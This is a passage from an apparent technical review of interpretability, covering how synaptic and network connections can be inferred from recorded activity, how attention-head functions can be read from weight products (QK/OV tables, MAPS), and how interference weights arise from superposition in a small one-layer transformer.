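| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In every solution w2 is at least 0.5, so the second connection must exist and be excitatory. The first can be excitatory, inhibitory or absent. Its sign becomes certain only if the size of the weights is limited. For example, if √(w1² + w2²) must be less than 1, w1 must be positive.

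The same approach works for a unit with many inputs. Each input pattern that makes the unit respond fixes one combination of its weights exactly. A pattern that leaves the unit silent restricts one combination to half its range, and untested combinations can take any value. In a recurrent network at rest, Biswas and Fitzgerald can treat each unit separately because the recorded activity of all the units determines the input to each one.

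When the input patterns are at right angles to one another and have length one, there is an exact rule for when a connection must exist. Let y be the length of the vector of the receiving unit's responses, and let W be the largest plausible length of its weight vector. The connection is certain if y exceeds

y_cr = W √[(s² + u²) / (r² + s² + u²)].

Here r measures how well the sending unit's activity correlates with the receiving unit's responses, s measures sender activity that, given this correlation, should have made the receiver respond but did not, and u measures the part of the sender's activity that the patterns don't test. A high r therefore makes a connection easier to establish, while a high s or u makes it harder.

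Rescaling the patterns in the example to length one gives y = 1/√2. For the first connection, r² and s² are both 0.5 and u is 0, so y_cr is W/√2 and the connection is certain only if W is less than 1. The second input is negative when the unit is silent, which is consistent with a positive weight. Its s and y_cr are therefore both 0, and the connection is certain whatever the limit on the weights.

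A small increase in measurement error can make the sign of a connection uncertain. Suppose that the unit's response to (1, −1) is 0.1 instead of 0. The only exact solution is then w1 = 0.55 and w2 = 0.45. If the measurement could be wrong by slightly less than 0.1, the weights could differ only slightly from these values. But if it could be wrong by 0.1, the true response might be zero, and all the solutions with a negative w1 become possible again.

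*ApproxBrain* (2026) examines minimal circuits in a model built from a connectome. Removing one interneuron from a published circuit destroyed the circuit's ability to do its task, but putting a different neuron in its place restored most of that ability. The replacement circuit failed at an error tolerance of 0.05 and passed at 0.10, so whether the original interneuron was necessary depended on the tolerance chosen.

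Biswas and Fitzgerald tested their rule on simulated networks, including about 4,500 versions of a small recurrent network, all trained to give nearly the same responses. They found no violations of the full rule, which accounts for both the threshold and the noise. A simpler rule that treated the units as linear sometimes predicted the wrong sign. In feedforward networks of up to 100 inputs, about 16% of the connections were certain when there were as many patterns as connections, and about 7% when there were half as many patterns.

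Even complete recordings left most connections undetermined in these simulations. Real recordings would usually be less complete, and natural stimuli produce correlated patterns, for which Biswas and Fitzgerald give only a conservative bound. They also considered only steady activity. Within those limits, the method's predictions are unusually testable, because an anatomist can check whether a synapse exists.

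### Wiring diagrams without strengths

A connectome that shows only which neurons connect may still reveal what kinds of computation are possible. In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, Talpir and Schneidman (2026) tested this on every possible wiring diagram for three and four neurons, excluding self-connections. With four neurons, there are 4,096 diagrams and 65,536 functions that turn four binary inputs into one binary output. Talpir and Schneidman trained each network on each function from ten random starts and counted how many functions it could learn to compute perfectly in three time steps.

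Most networks could learn only a small fraction of the functions. The number of connections poorly predicted how many a network could learn, and some sparse networks did better than denser ones. Networks did much better with short loops, either between two neurons that connect to each other or around a ring of three. They did worse when some neurons had no connections to the rest of the network. The number of connections and the numbers of each kind of loop together predicted most of what the complete wiring diagram could. Counting all 16 possible connection patterns among three neurons gave nearly perfect predictions.

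The near-perfect result may partly reflect recognition of networks already seen in training. Talpir and Schneidman randomly chose half the networks to train the predictor and used the rest to test it, but only 218 of the 4,096 diagrams are distinct once the numbering of the neurons is ignored. Most test networks would therefore have had renumbered copies in the training half, with the same pattern counts and the same ability. The result with three numbers is more informative because many different diagrams share the same few values.

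The capacity of small networks also did not predict that of larger ones. Even fully connected networks learned hardly any randomly chosen functions once they had six or more neurons. Adding neurons that receive no direct input greatly improved how well the networks approximated these functions. Short loops still helped, and not simply because they spread information further. Talpir and Schneidman built networks that had no three-neuron loops but let signals reach as many neurons as possible within three steps, and these performed poorly. They suggest that loops act as a short-term memory.

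None of these measures predicts what a particular network computes. When a wiring diagram can support tens of thousands of functions, the weights and biases determine which one the network computes. If a network fails to learn a function, that also doesn't prove that its wiring makes the function impossible, since other training methods might succeed.

### When the biases are known

Nobody has to infer the gains or biases of a trained artificial network. The weights file also contains the biases, and the nonlinearity is part of the design, so anyone can calculate the activity of every unit for any input without choosing a few neurons to record or using the task to fill in missing values. In Biswas and Fitzgerald's example, recordings of the first two responses can't distinguish the three solutions in the table, but anyone who can see w2 can predict the third response.

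Biswas and Fitzgerald's analysis still applies to artificial ReLU networks, where it could identify which of the known weights are necessary for a particular set of responses.

Reading only the weights leaves the same ambiguity as in the first table of this section. In the gating network, turning on the cue changes the unit's input by −2, just as a bias of −2 would. A change of context can therefore act on an artificial network like a new set of biases, even though its stored biases stay the same.

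*Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024) studies an extreme case, in which the weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the biases. Reading the weights of such a network would reveal nothing about its task, because training never changed them.

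## Reading attention heads from their parameters

Each attention head in a transformer computes a new attention pattern for each text, so which token positions exchange information depends on the context. The head's weight matrices stay the same, and Elhage and colleagues showed that two products of these matrices are enough to describe the head.

Let x_j be the residual stream at position j. The head multiplies x_j by a matrix W_Q to get a query, by W_K to get a key and by W_V to get a value. The score that position i gives to position j is the dot product of i's query and j's key:

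score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

The model divides the scores by a constant and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the total. This gives the attention weights A(i, j), which are positive and add up to 1 over position i and all earlier positions. A fourth matrix, W_O, turns values back into stream vectors, so the head adds the following vector to the stream at position i:

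Σ_j A(i, j) (W_O W_V) x_j

An attention head uses the query-key (QK) product, W_Qᵀ W_K, to score which positions to attend to, and the output-value (OV) product, W_O W_V, to compute what it writes to the residual stream from those positions. If a researcher records the attention weights for one text and holds them fixed, the head's output becomes a linear function of the residual stream, determined by those weights and the OV product.

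The individual entries of these products mean little, because one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues therefore expressed the products in terms of tokens. The embedding matrix W_E turns each token into its first stream vector, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns a stream vector into a score for each token. The product W_U (W_O W_V) W_E has one entry for every pair of tokens, giving how much the head raises the second token's score if it attends only to the first. Similarly, the entries of W_Eᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) W_E give how strongly each token attends to each other token.

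### A vocabulary of three tokens

Suppose a model has only three tokens, "France", "Paris" and "is", and a two-dimensional residual stream. The embeddings are (1, 0) for "France", (0, 1) for "Paris" and (−1, −1) for "is", and the unembedding uses the same vectors. One head's OV product has rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), so the head reads the first coordinate, doubles it and writes the result to the second.

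| Token attended to | Vector written | Change in score of "France" | Change in score of "Paris" | Change in score of "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Paris | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| is | (0, −2) | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The first row maps a country to its capital. The entry from "is" to itself is just as large but useless, and exists only because three tokens share two dimensions.

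How much each row matters depends on the QK product. Suppose the query is the negative of the sum of the two coordinates and the key is the first coordinate. The token "is" then has a query of 2, and the keys are 1 for "France", 0 for "Paris" and −1 for "is".

| Text | Attention from the last token | Change in score of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| France is | 98% to "France", 2% to "is" | 1.93 |
| France Paris | 27% to "France", 73% to "Paris" | 0.54 |
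| Paris is | 88% to "Paris", 12% to "is" | −0.24 |

The OV table is the same for all three texts, so it shows what the head can do but not when it does it.

With a real vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has some 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues searched for the largest entries in transformers with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, and found that most heads mainly copy, raising the score of whatever token they attend to. The tables also explained some of the models' odd mistakes. A head's attention depends on the earlier token and the current one, while its output depends on the earlier token and the predicted one, so a single head cannot set a separate score for each combination of the three. If it raises the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at".

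### Searching the tables for known operations

In larger models, nobody can browse billions of entries for each of a thousand heads. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, automated the search with a method called MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS). To score a head for an operation such as "country to capital", they:

1. collect pairs of single tokens that express it, such as France and Paris or Egypt and Cairo;
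2. compute the head's OV table;
3. check, for each pair, whether the second token is among the k highest entries in the first token's row;
4. take the share of pairs that pass as the head's score.

For most operations k is 10, or 25 in Llama-3.1 models, whose vocabulary is larger. A head counts as implementing the operation if its score reaches 15%. Reversing the signs of the table identifies heads that suppress the second token. To check that the threshold was high enough, Elhelo and Geva replaced the OV products with random matrices of similar size. In five of their six language models, no random matrix reached the threshold for any operation. In the sixth, GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 random matrices did, compared with 250 trained heads.

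In every model but the largest, Elhelo and Geva passed the token embeddings through the model's first MLP layer before applying the formula. This brought the embeddings closer to what later heads receive. They also ignored the heads' bias terms.

### Do the scores predict what the heads do?

Elhelo and Geva tested 20 operations, including finding a word's first letter, forming a past tense, naming a country's language and translating into Spanish. They put each word into short prompts such as "This is a document about England", multiplied each head's actual output at that word by the unembedding matrix, and calculated the same kind of score from the result. They did this once with every head forced to attend only to that word and once with normal attention. The table gives the correlation across heads between the score from the weights and the score from the running model, first with forced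 and then with normal attention.

| Operation | Llama-3.1 8B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-2 xl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.95, 0.91 | 0.98, 0.88 |
| Copying a name | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.94, 0.62 | 0.97, 0.70 |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.89, 0.79 | 0.89, 0.67 | 0.96, 0.68 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67, 0.36 | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.61, 0.20 |

With forced attention, the test mainly checks whether the residual stream at a word still resembles the word's embedding closely enough for the table to apply, and for most operations it does. Normal attention reintroduces context, and several correlations fall sharply. The results held reasonably well for words that the models split into several tokens, even though the scores came only from single-token words.

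These correlations are a weaker test of MAPS than they seem, because many heads score near zero on both measures. In Llama-3.1 70B, 26 of the 5,120 heads passed the threshold for country to capital. A high correlation therefore shows that MAPS can pick out the few heads that matter, but it is weaker evidence that MAPS measures how strongly each one acts.

Elhelo and Geva also removed heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and tested the model on prompts that require the operation. For comparison, they removed the same number of other heads at random.

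| Model and operation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removing high-scoring heads | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 75 | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Pythia 12B, copying | 150 | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to capital | 118 | 84% | 29% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to language | 133 | 96% | 90% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, noun to pronoun | 35 | 98% | 98% | 99% |

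In Pythia 12B the damage was also fairly specific, since accuracy on two unrelated tasks stayed at about 90% after the country-to-capital heads were removed. It was less specific elsewhere. In GPT-2 xl, removing the heads that map objects to their categories lowered accuracy on that task from 71% to 32%, and also lowered it from 71% to 41% on a control task.

The removals don't show that the heads above the threshold are solely responsible for the model's performance. Only 31 heads in Pythia 12B passed the threshold for country to capital, so most of the 75 that Elhelo and Geva removed scored below it. In the last row of the table, the weights predicted the heads' outputs well, with a correlation of 0.79 under normal attention, but failed to predict the effect of removing the heads. The model did just as well without them. The heads do promote the right pronouns, but other heads or the MLP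 layers can presumably supply them too.

### Heads that earlier studies had missed

Earlier researchers had found heads in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium by watching the models perform tasks such as choosing which of two names completes a sentence. MAPS recovered the main heads that copy or suppress names and those that produce capitals. It also found 25 heads in the small model and 46 in the medium one that implement similar operations but had not been recognised in the earlier analyses. It missed two backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when researchers remove the main ones.

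The additional name-copying heads that MAPS found in GPT-2 small may have gone unnoticed because they play no part in the task under study, or MAPS may have been wrong about them. To check, Elhelo and Geva forced these heads to attend to a name. The heads' outputs closely matched the scores from their weights (a correlation of 0.94), so they do copy names if they attend to them.

The OV table does not show whether these heads attend in a given prompt, because the weights are the same for every prompt. Head 11 in layer 8 has a score of 0.88 from its weights. Its score at run time is 0.23 when the model reads "This is a document about" followed by a name, and 0.92 when the prompt gives two examples of a name followed by the same name.

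### Heads without a label

A list of 20 operations will miss any operation that nobody thought to include. To describe a head without such a list, Elhelo and Geva first find the tokens it acts on most strongly. They multiply each token's embedding by the OV product and divide the length of the result by the length of the embedding. In the three-token example, this ratio is 2 for "France", 1.41 for "is" and 0 for "Paris". They then take the 30 tokens with the highest ratios, list the five highest entries in each token's row, and ask the language model GPT-4o to describe the pattern or say that there is none.

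Taking the largest entries in the whole table would have been easier, but tokens with long embeddings produce large entries in every head, and the top entries may all come from a single row. The two procedures select almost entirely different pairs.

GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The share was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers and much lower in the early ones. One head maps periods of time to longer ones, such as "week" to "month" and "month" to "year". Another maps medical terms to parts of the body, and a third links terms from science fiction to others from the same fictional world.

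Five graduate students checked 272 of these heads. GPT-4o agreed with them on whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases, and in most of the others it described a pattern they could not see. It rarely missed a visible pattern, and the students rated fewer than 2% of its descriptions of visible patterns as poor. But they compared each description with the list of token pairs, not with the head's behaviour on text. Their ratings therefore support GPT-4o's descriptions of the token pairs, but the evidence that those pairs reflect what the heads do still comes from the correlations and removals.

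### What a token table leaves out

The attention pattern is the largest omission, and adding the QK table would not fully correct this. Both tables are computed as if each position still held the embedding of its own token. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is already false in the second layer, because first-layer heads have written information from other positions into the residual stream.

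Suppose an earlier head in the three-token model has added the vector for "France" at the position of "Paris". The stream there is now (1, 1) instead of (0, 1), and the country-to-capital head writes (0, 2) when it attends to that position. But the table predicts no effect, because its row for "Paris" contains only zeros.

MAPS finds few operations in early layers. Elhelo and Geva suggest this is because those layers may not yet work with anything that resembles the output vocabulary. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, also identifies this mismatch as the main limitation of projecting a model's internal vectors onto its vocabulary. An operation that no pair of tokens can express, such as completing an idiom, cannot appear in the table at any layer.

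Most transformers also normalise the stream before each attention layer, rescaling it by a factor that depends on everything the stream contains at that position. This multiplies a row of the OV table by a positive number, which doesn't change the order of its entries, so the ranks that MAPS uses stay the same. But if rescaling halves every stream vector in "France is", the queries and keys both halve and the scores fall to a quarter of their original values, which lowers the attention to "France" from 98% to 73%.

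The model needs information about the order of the tokens. Some of the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend mainly to the current or previous position, whatever token is there. Many models now use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. As a result, each head in effect has a different QK product for every distance between two tokens.

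### Explaining attention with features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, replaced tokens with features, so that their account could include information from earlier layers. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each stream vector as a sum of a few features. Apart from a bias and a remainder that the features fail to capture, a head's attention score is then

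score(i, j) = Σ_m Σ_n a_m(i) a_n(j) f_mᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) f_n,

where f_m is the direction of feature m and a_m(i) is its activation at position i. The part that contains the QK product is a fixed virtual weight between two features, but the activations have to come from running the model.

Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". An OV table could show that the relevant heads copy names, but not why they attend to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found that an earlier head had moved information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it activated a feature for names of aunts and uncles. The copying heads attend to tokens with that feature. When the researchers removed it from the keys of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. A table of token pairs misses this effect because it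 has a single entry for "Aunt" and "Sally", whether or not the text calls Sally an aunt.

In another case, two sets of heads respond to the same pair of words in opposite ways. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In one set of heads, features for "yellow" and "banana" raise the attention score, while features for "red" and "banana" lower it. In the other set, the first pair lowers the score and the second raises it. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from yes to no.

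This is strong evidence about these prompts, but it explains the scores and not the attention pattern. A position's share of attention also depends on the scores of all the other positions, and Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find which of those scores mattered.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, looked at heads over a wide range of texts and found more heads whose OV side is simple but whose QK side is not. One head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because its QK product matches the vowel sounds. It then copies the line break as an ordinary copying head would, so its OV table would not reveal that the head responds to rhyme.

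They also found a head that seems to detect things that don't belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's query and key matrices explain this result. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities are slightly similar (an average cosine similarity of 0.17). After projection through these matrices, their similarity is −0.47, while the similarity between countries and cities in other countries is close to zero.

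The same head is much harder to interpret on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attends from the "Ivory" of "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a", where an earlier head had written features for Zambia. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as the mismatch account predicts. They still don't think they have fully described what the head does.

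### Later attempts to read heads without data

Several projects in 2026 again used only the weights. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) summarises each QK product by its singular values, the sizes of its rank-one parts. A few large values mean that a few directions dominate the head's attention, which is consistent with a head that searches the whole text for relevant content. Many values of similar size are consistent with a head that relies mostly on recent tokens. Unlike MAPS, this method gives some information about where a head attends, but it identifies only a broad type of behaviour.

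*From Weights to Concepts* applies a similar decomposition to the OV products of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and describes each rank-one part as a combination of a few concepts. Since a head can do several things at once, labelling its parts separately may be more informative than labelling the whole head. These labels depend on the parts lining up with the model's own features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* found no sound justification for this assumption in earlier work. It demonstrates the alignment in a model whose features researchers can observe directly, and derives conditions under which to expect it.

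*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses activations to find interpretable parts of the space in which queries and keys interact. It also measures how much of an attention score those parts leave unexplained, which a list of plausible labels would not show.

A single head may also be the wrong unit to label. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes attention to the previous token as performed jointly by heads that use different parts of the stream. Conversely, Luger and colleagues found one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three unrelated functions: it links line breaks, the pieces of long words, and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The features suggested that the head treats every year from 1000 to 1999 alike, but when the researchers tested each year, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

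## Large weights that do nothing or do harm in a one-layer transformer

The three-token model in the last section had a large but useless entry in its OV table because its tokens shared two dimensions. Language models pass thousands of tokens, and possibly millions of features, through a far narrower residual stream, so they should have many such entries. Researchers at Anthropic have tried to find out how many there are and whether a reader can tell them from useful ones.

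### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to pass three features unchanged through a two-dimensional stream. Ideally, each feature would connect to itself with a weight of 1 and to the other two with a weight of 0. This matrix of weights has rank three, but any matrix that factors through two dimensions has rank at most two, so no choice of directions can produce it.

The most even compromise is to give the features unit vectors 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). If the network reads each feature along the same direction in which it writes it, the virtual weight between two features is the dot product of their vectors. The weight is 1 between a feature and itself, and cos 120° = −0.5 between any two different features. A ReLU then removes some of the resulting errors.

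| Active features | Values before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| feature 1 at 1 | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| features 1 and 2 at 1 | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| feature 1 at 1, feature 2 at 0.4 | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |

The output is perfect when one feature is active, but when two are active, each loses half its strength, and a weak feature can disappear. The ReLU can only remove negative values from inactive features, so the arrangement works well only if the features are rarely active together.

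Adding more features creates positive errors too. With five features at equal angles in two dimensions, each has a weight of about 0.31 to its two nearest neighbours. A single active feature therefore produces a small positive output for each neighbour, which the ReLU does not remove. A bias of −0.31 would reduce those outputs to zero, but would also reduce the active feature's output from 1 to 0.69.

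The name for this forced overlap among weights is weight superposition. It arises here even though the three features are the right ones.

### What counts as interference

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies trained networks of this kind and proposes two definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal weight, which is roughly the weight that training would produce if every pair of features had its own adjustable connection. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) or leaves it unchanged.

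The definitions agree in the three-feature example. The ideal weight from feature 1 to feature 2 is 0, so the whole −0.5 is interference. Deleting it also never makes the output worse, and restores feature 2 to full strength when both features are active. The definitions disagree when a connection should have a weight of 1 but has a weight of 0.7 in the trained network. This connection contains interference of −0.3 when compared with the ideal, but the whole connection is useful if judged by its effect on the loss.

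Olah, Turner and Conerly trained a network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, then trained a second one from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. This makes sense if interference depends on which features happen to end up near each other.

In a harder toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated set of connections to learn, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, as they seem to in language models. Discarding the small weights therefore wouldn't remove all the interference. Olah, Turner and Conerly describe these results as very preliminary. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) later ranked the virtual weights of a toy model of this type with a method that accounts for how weights interact when several are removed together. Keeping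 only the best-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, which is direct evidence that some of the rest did harm.

Some connections between different features are useful, however, rather than noise. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that their overlap strengthens the signal. The loss-based definition can account for this because it doesn't assume which features should connect.

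### Expanding a small transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied this definition to a real but very small language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The model has one attention layer with four heads, one MLP layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. It was trained on English text and computer code, and it has no normalisation layers, so nothing rescales its virtual weights.

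Tokens and output scores have obvious meanings, but the MLP's 1,024 hidden units often respond to several unrelated things. Turner and colleagues therefore trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to predict the MLP's output from the same input. Each feature works in three steps:

1. It computes the dot product of the stream with its own reading direction and adds a bias.
2. It keeps the result as its activation if this exceeds a learned threshold, and otherwise outputs zero.
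3. It multiplies its own writing direction by the activation and adds the result to the predicted output.

Training penalises both prediction errors and large activations, but Turner and colleagues found that several of their features had more than one meaning. At each token, they added back the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder missed. The expanded model therefore gives exactly the same predictions as the transformer, but the scores for individual weights don't cover the added part.

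They then multiplied the matrices along every path to get the virtual weights. The inputs include 1,024 positions as well as the 4,096 tokens, because the model adds a fixed vector for each position to the residual stream.

| Connection | Virtual weights, in millions |
|---|---|
| Token or position to output score | 21 |
| Token or position to feature | 21 |
| Feature to output score | 17 |
| Pair of tokens or positions to attention score (QK), four heads | 105 |
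| Token or position through a head (OV) to output score, four heads | 84 |
| Token or position through a head (OV) to feature, four heads | 84 |

The total is about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of original parameters. Context has an effect only through the attention patterns and the features' thresholds.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues gave each virtual weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed, so it is positive for useful weights and negative for harmful ones.

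To calculate effectiveness, let a be the vector of changes that the weight makes to the output scores on a given token, and let p be the model's probabilities for the next token. Then

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)],

where Var_p(a) is the variance of the entries of a, weighted by p, and E is the average over text. The formula approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the predictions with and without the weight. Raising every score by the same amount gives a variance of zero, as it should, because the softmax then produces the same probabilities as before.

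For a weight w that affects only the score of token j, the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)],

where s is the activity of the source, which is 1 when an input token is present and 0 when it isn't. A large weight to a token that the model already considers almost impossible therefore has hardly any effect.

The helpfulness of such a weight also has an exact formula. When the source is active, removing the weight changes the loss by

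ln(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw))) + sw,

but the final term, sw, applies only if j really is the next token. If w is positive, the logarithm is always negative. It represents the cost of moving probability to j when some other token comes next. The final term represents the benefit of being right.

Two hypothetical weights from the same input token show how a weight's scores can differ from its size. The figures count only occasions when that token is present.

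| | Weight to a plausible token | Weight to an implausible token |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | 1 | 3 |
| Probability the model gives the token | 0.3 | 0.00001 |
| How often the token actually comes next | 30% | never |
| Effectiveness | 0.105 | 0.000045 |
| Helpfulness | 0.09 | −0.00001 |

The larger weight is harmful, but its effect is over two thousand times weaker than that of the smaller one. Because the harm is so small, training exerts little pressure to remove the weight.

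Estimating effectiveness takes little enough compute that Turner and colleagues did it for all 331 million weights, over 537 million tokens of text. Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of compute for weights that don't lead directly to the output, because it requires removing each one and running the model again. Determining whether a weight helps on average also takes a lot of text, because most weights help on some tokens and do harm on others.

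### A continuation that never occurs

The training text includes some academic titles in capital letters, and the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". The direct path from the current token and position raises the score of "Mrs" the most, the attention path raises "ely" the most, and the MLP path raises "ATION" the most. "E" still gets the highest overall score because all three paths raise its score somewhat.

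The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any output token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The final term of the formula above therefore never applies, so the weight can only do harm. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths lower the score of "utions" enough to keep its probability tiny.

Sorting by effectiveness gives a much more sensible list of what follows "IN". "T" comes first and "E" second, and the other top entries are also capital letters or groups of capitals that could continue a word. The size of a weight from "IN" is only weakly related to how helpful the weight is.

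This example of interference is particularly convincing because it involves only an input token and an output token. Readers can see that the weight is useless on this text without trusting the transcoder or anyone's description of a feature.

### When the largest weights are the useful ones

Large weights can also be helpful, as they are for one transcoder feature that responds to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights go to the East Asian full stop and to the first bytes of Chinese characters, which the tokenizer splits into several pieces. Its strongest negative weights go to pieces of European words, such as "European" and "fran". Sorting the tokens by effectiveness instead of weight barely changes the list.

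Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights go to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, though some harmful weights remain among the effective ones. A reader can't tell from the sizes of the weights alone that the largest weights are a reliable guide to the Chinese feature but not to the French one.

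### Position weights that cancel out

A third feature responds strongly to line breaks within repeated declarations in computer code. Judging by its direct input weights, however, it would appear to detect how far along the text the model is, because the largest positive weights come from positions in the text. The weight from the line-break token is positive but weak. The strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens, such as spaces, even though some of these activate the feature slightly.

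The position weights are misleading because position also reaches the feature through the attention heads, with the opposite effect. When Turner and colleagues compared the two contributions across 271 texts, one fell by almost exactly as much as the other rose (a slope of −0.993). Their sum never exceeded about 30% of what the feature needs to become active.

The feature depends mainly on attention to earlier tokens that are common in code, such as "public" and ");". Line breaks and spaces in code receive similar amounts of input from this attention. But spaces have a strong negative direct weight, so they need much more of that input to activate the feature.

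Suppose the feature becomes active above 1 and earlier code contributes 1.5. A line break with a direct weight of 0.1 brings the total to 1.6 and activates the feature, while a space with a direct weight of −1 brings it to 0.5 and leaves the feature inactive. In ordinary prose, where earlier tokens might contribute 0.2, neither token activates it. So explaining why the feature responds to line breaks requires the negative weights from spaces, and sorting by effectiveness brings these weights to the top.

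The problem here differs from the one in the "utions" example. The position weights do change the feature's input, but another set of weights undoes the change. A reader who examined one family of connections at a time would miss this, even if every weight in it were accurate.

### How many weights the model needs

To see whether these examples were typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, as expected. Those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in every family the most helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training apparently gets the most consequential weights right but leaves errors among the rest.

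They then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, measured in nats. A rise of 0.01 nats means this probability falls by about 1% on average.

| Share of virtual weights kept | Number kept, in millions | Rise in loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 | 0.0001 |
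| 30% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 | 0.070 |

These are small losses for a model that does 4.94 nats better than random guessing, and removing the smallest weights first gave much worse results. But the average could hide serious errors on rare kinds of text, just as total rewards hid the inefficient routes of Hawes and Nolan's simplified networks. Performance was much worse when only 1% of the virtual weights remained, which is about the number of parameters in the original model.

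A better ranking would probably not reduce the number by much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Some of those measurements were too uncertain to count, but the clearly helpful weights alone would still total tens of millions across the whole model.

A small fraction of the weights provides most of the benefit. Turner and colleagues added up the helpfulness of all the helpful weights in the sample and found that 2.43% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total. For the full model, this is about 8 million weights, still almost three times the number of original parameters. Preserving 99% would take 13.6%, or 45 million. These figures assume that the effects of removing several weights add up, which they may not.

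The expanded model has more useful weights than the original has parameters. This is expected, because each original parameter contributes to many of the expanded weights, so they are not independent. For example, the 21 million connections from inputs to output scores all pass through the same 256 dimensions. Still, removing interference leaves too many useful weights for anyone to read.

### Looking for better units

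Turner and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is now the basis, the set of units between which they measure the weights. They suggest that the same model might need far fewer connections if it were described in terms of, say, languages or parts of speech instead of individual tokens. For example, if any of 100 tokens that end a word can precede any of 100 tokens that begin one, connecting them directly takes 10,000 weights, while connecting them through a single unit that represents the end of a word takes 200.

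They propose using their two scores to recognise a better basis, one in which almost all the weights are ineffective or harmful and only a few are useful. This is a plausible hope, but they haven't found such a basis, and their results don't show that one exists. Other researchers avoid the search by training networks to have mostly zero weights from the start.

Parameter decomposition, which splits the weight matrices themselves into new units, is an obvious candidate for separating useful connections from interference. It assumes that a network's weights are the sum of the weights for its separate mechanisms, which Olah, Turner and Conerly doubt. Suppose that two features share one dimension, one stored as a positive number and the other as a negative number, and that the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, but adding the weights for two separate doubling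 mechanisms would give 4. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that nobody has yet tested whether parameter decomposition can make this separation in a network where the interference is known.

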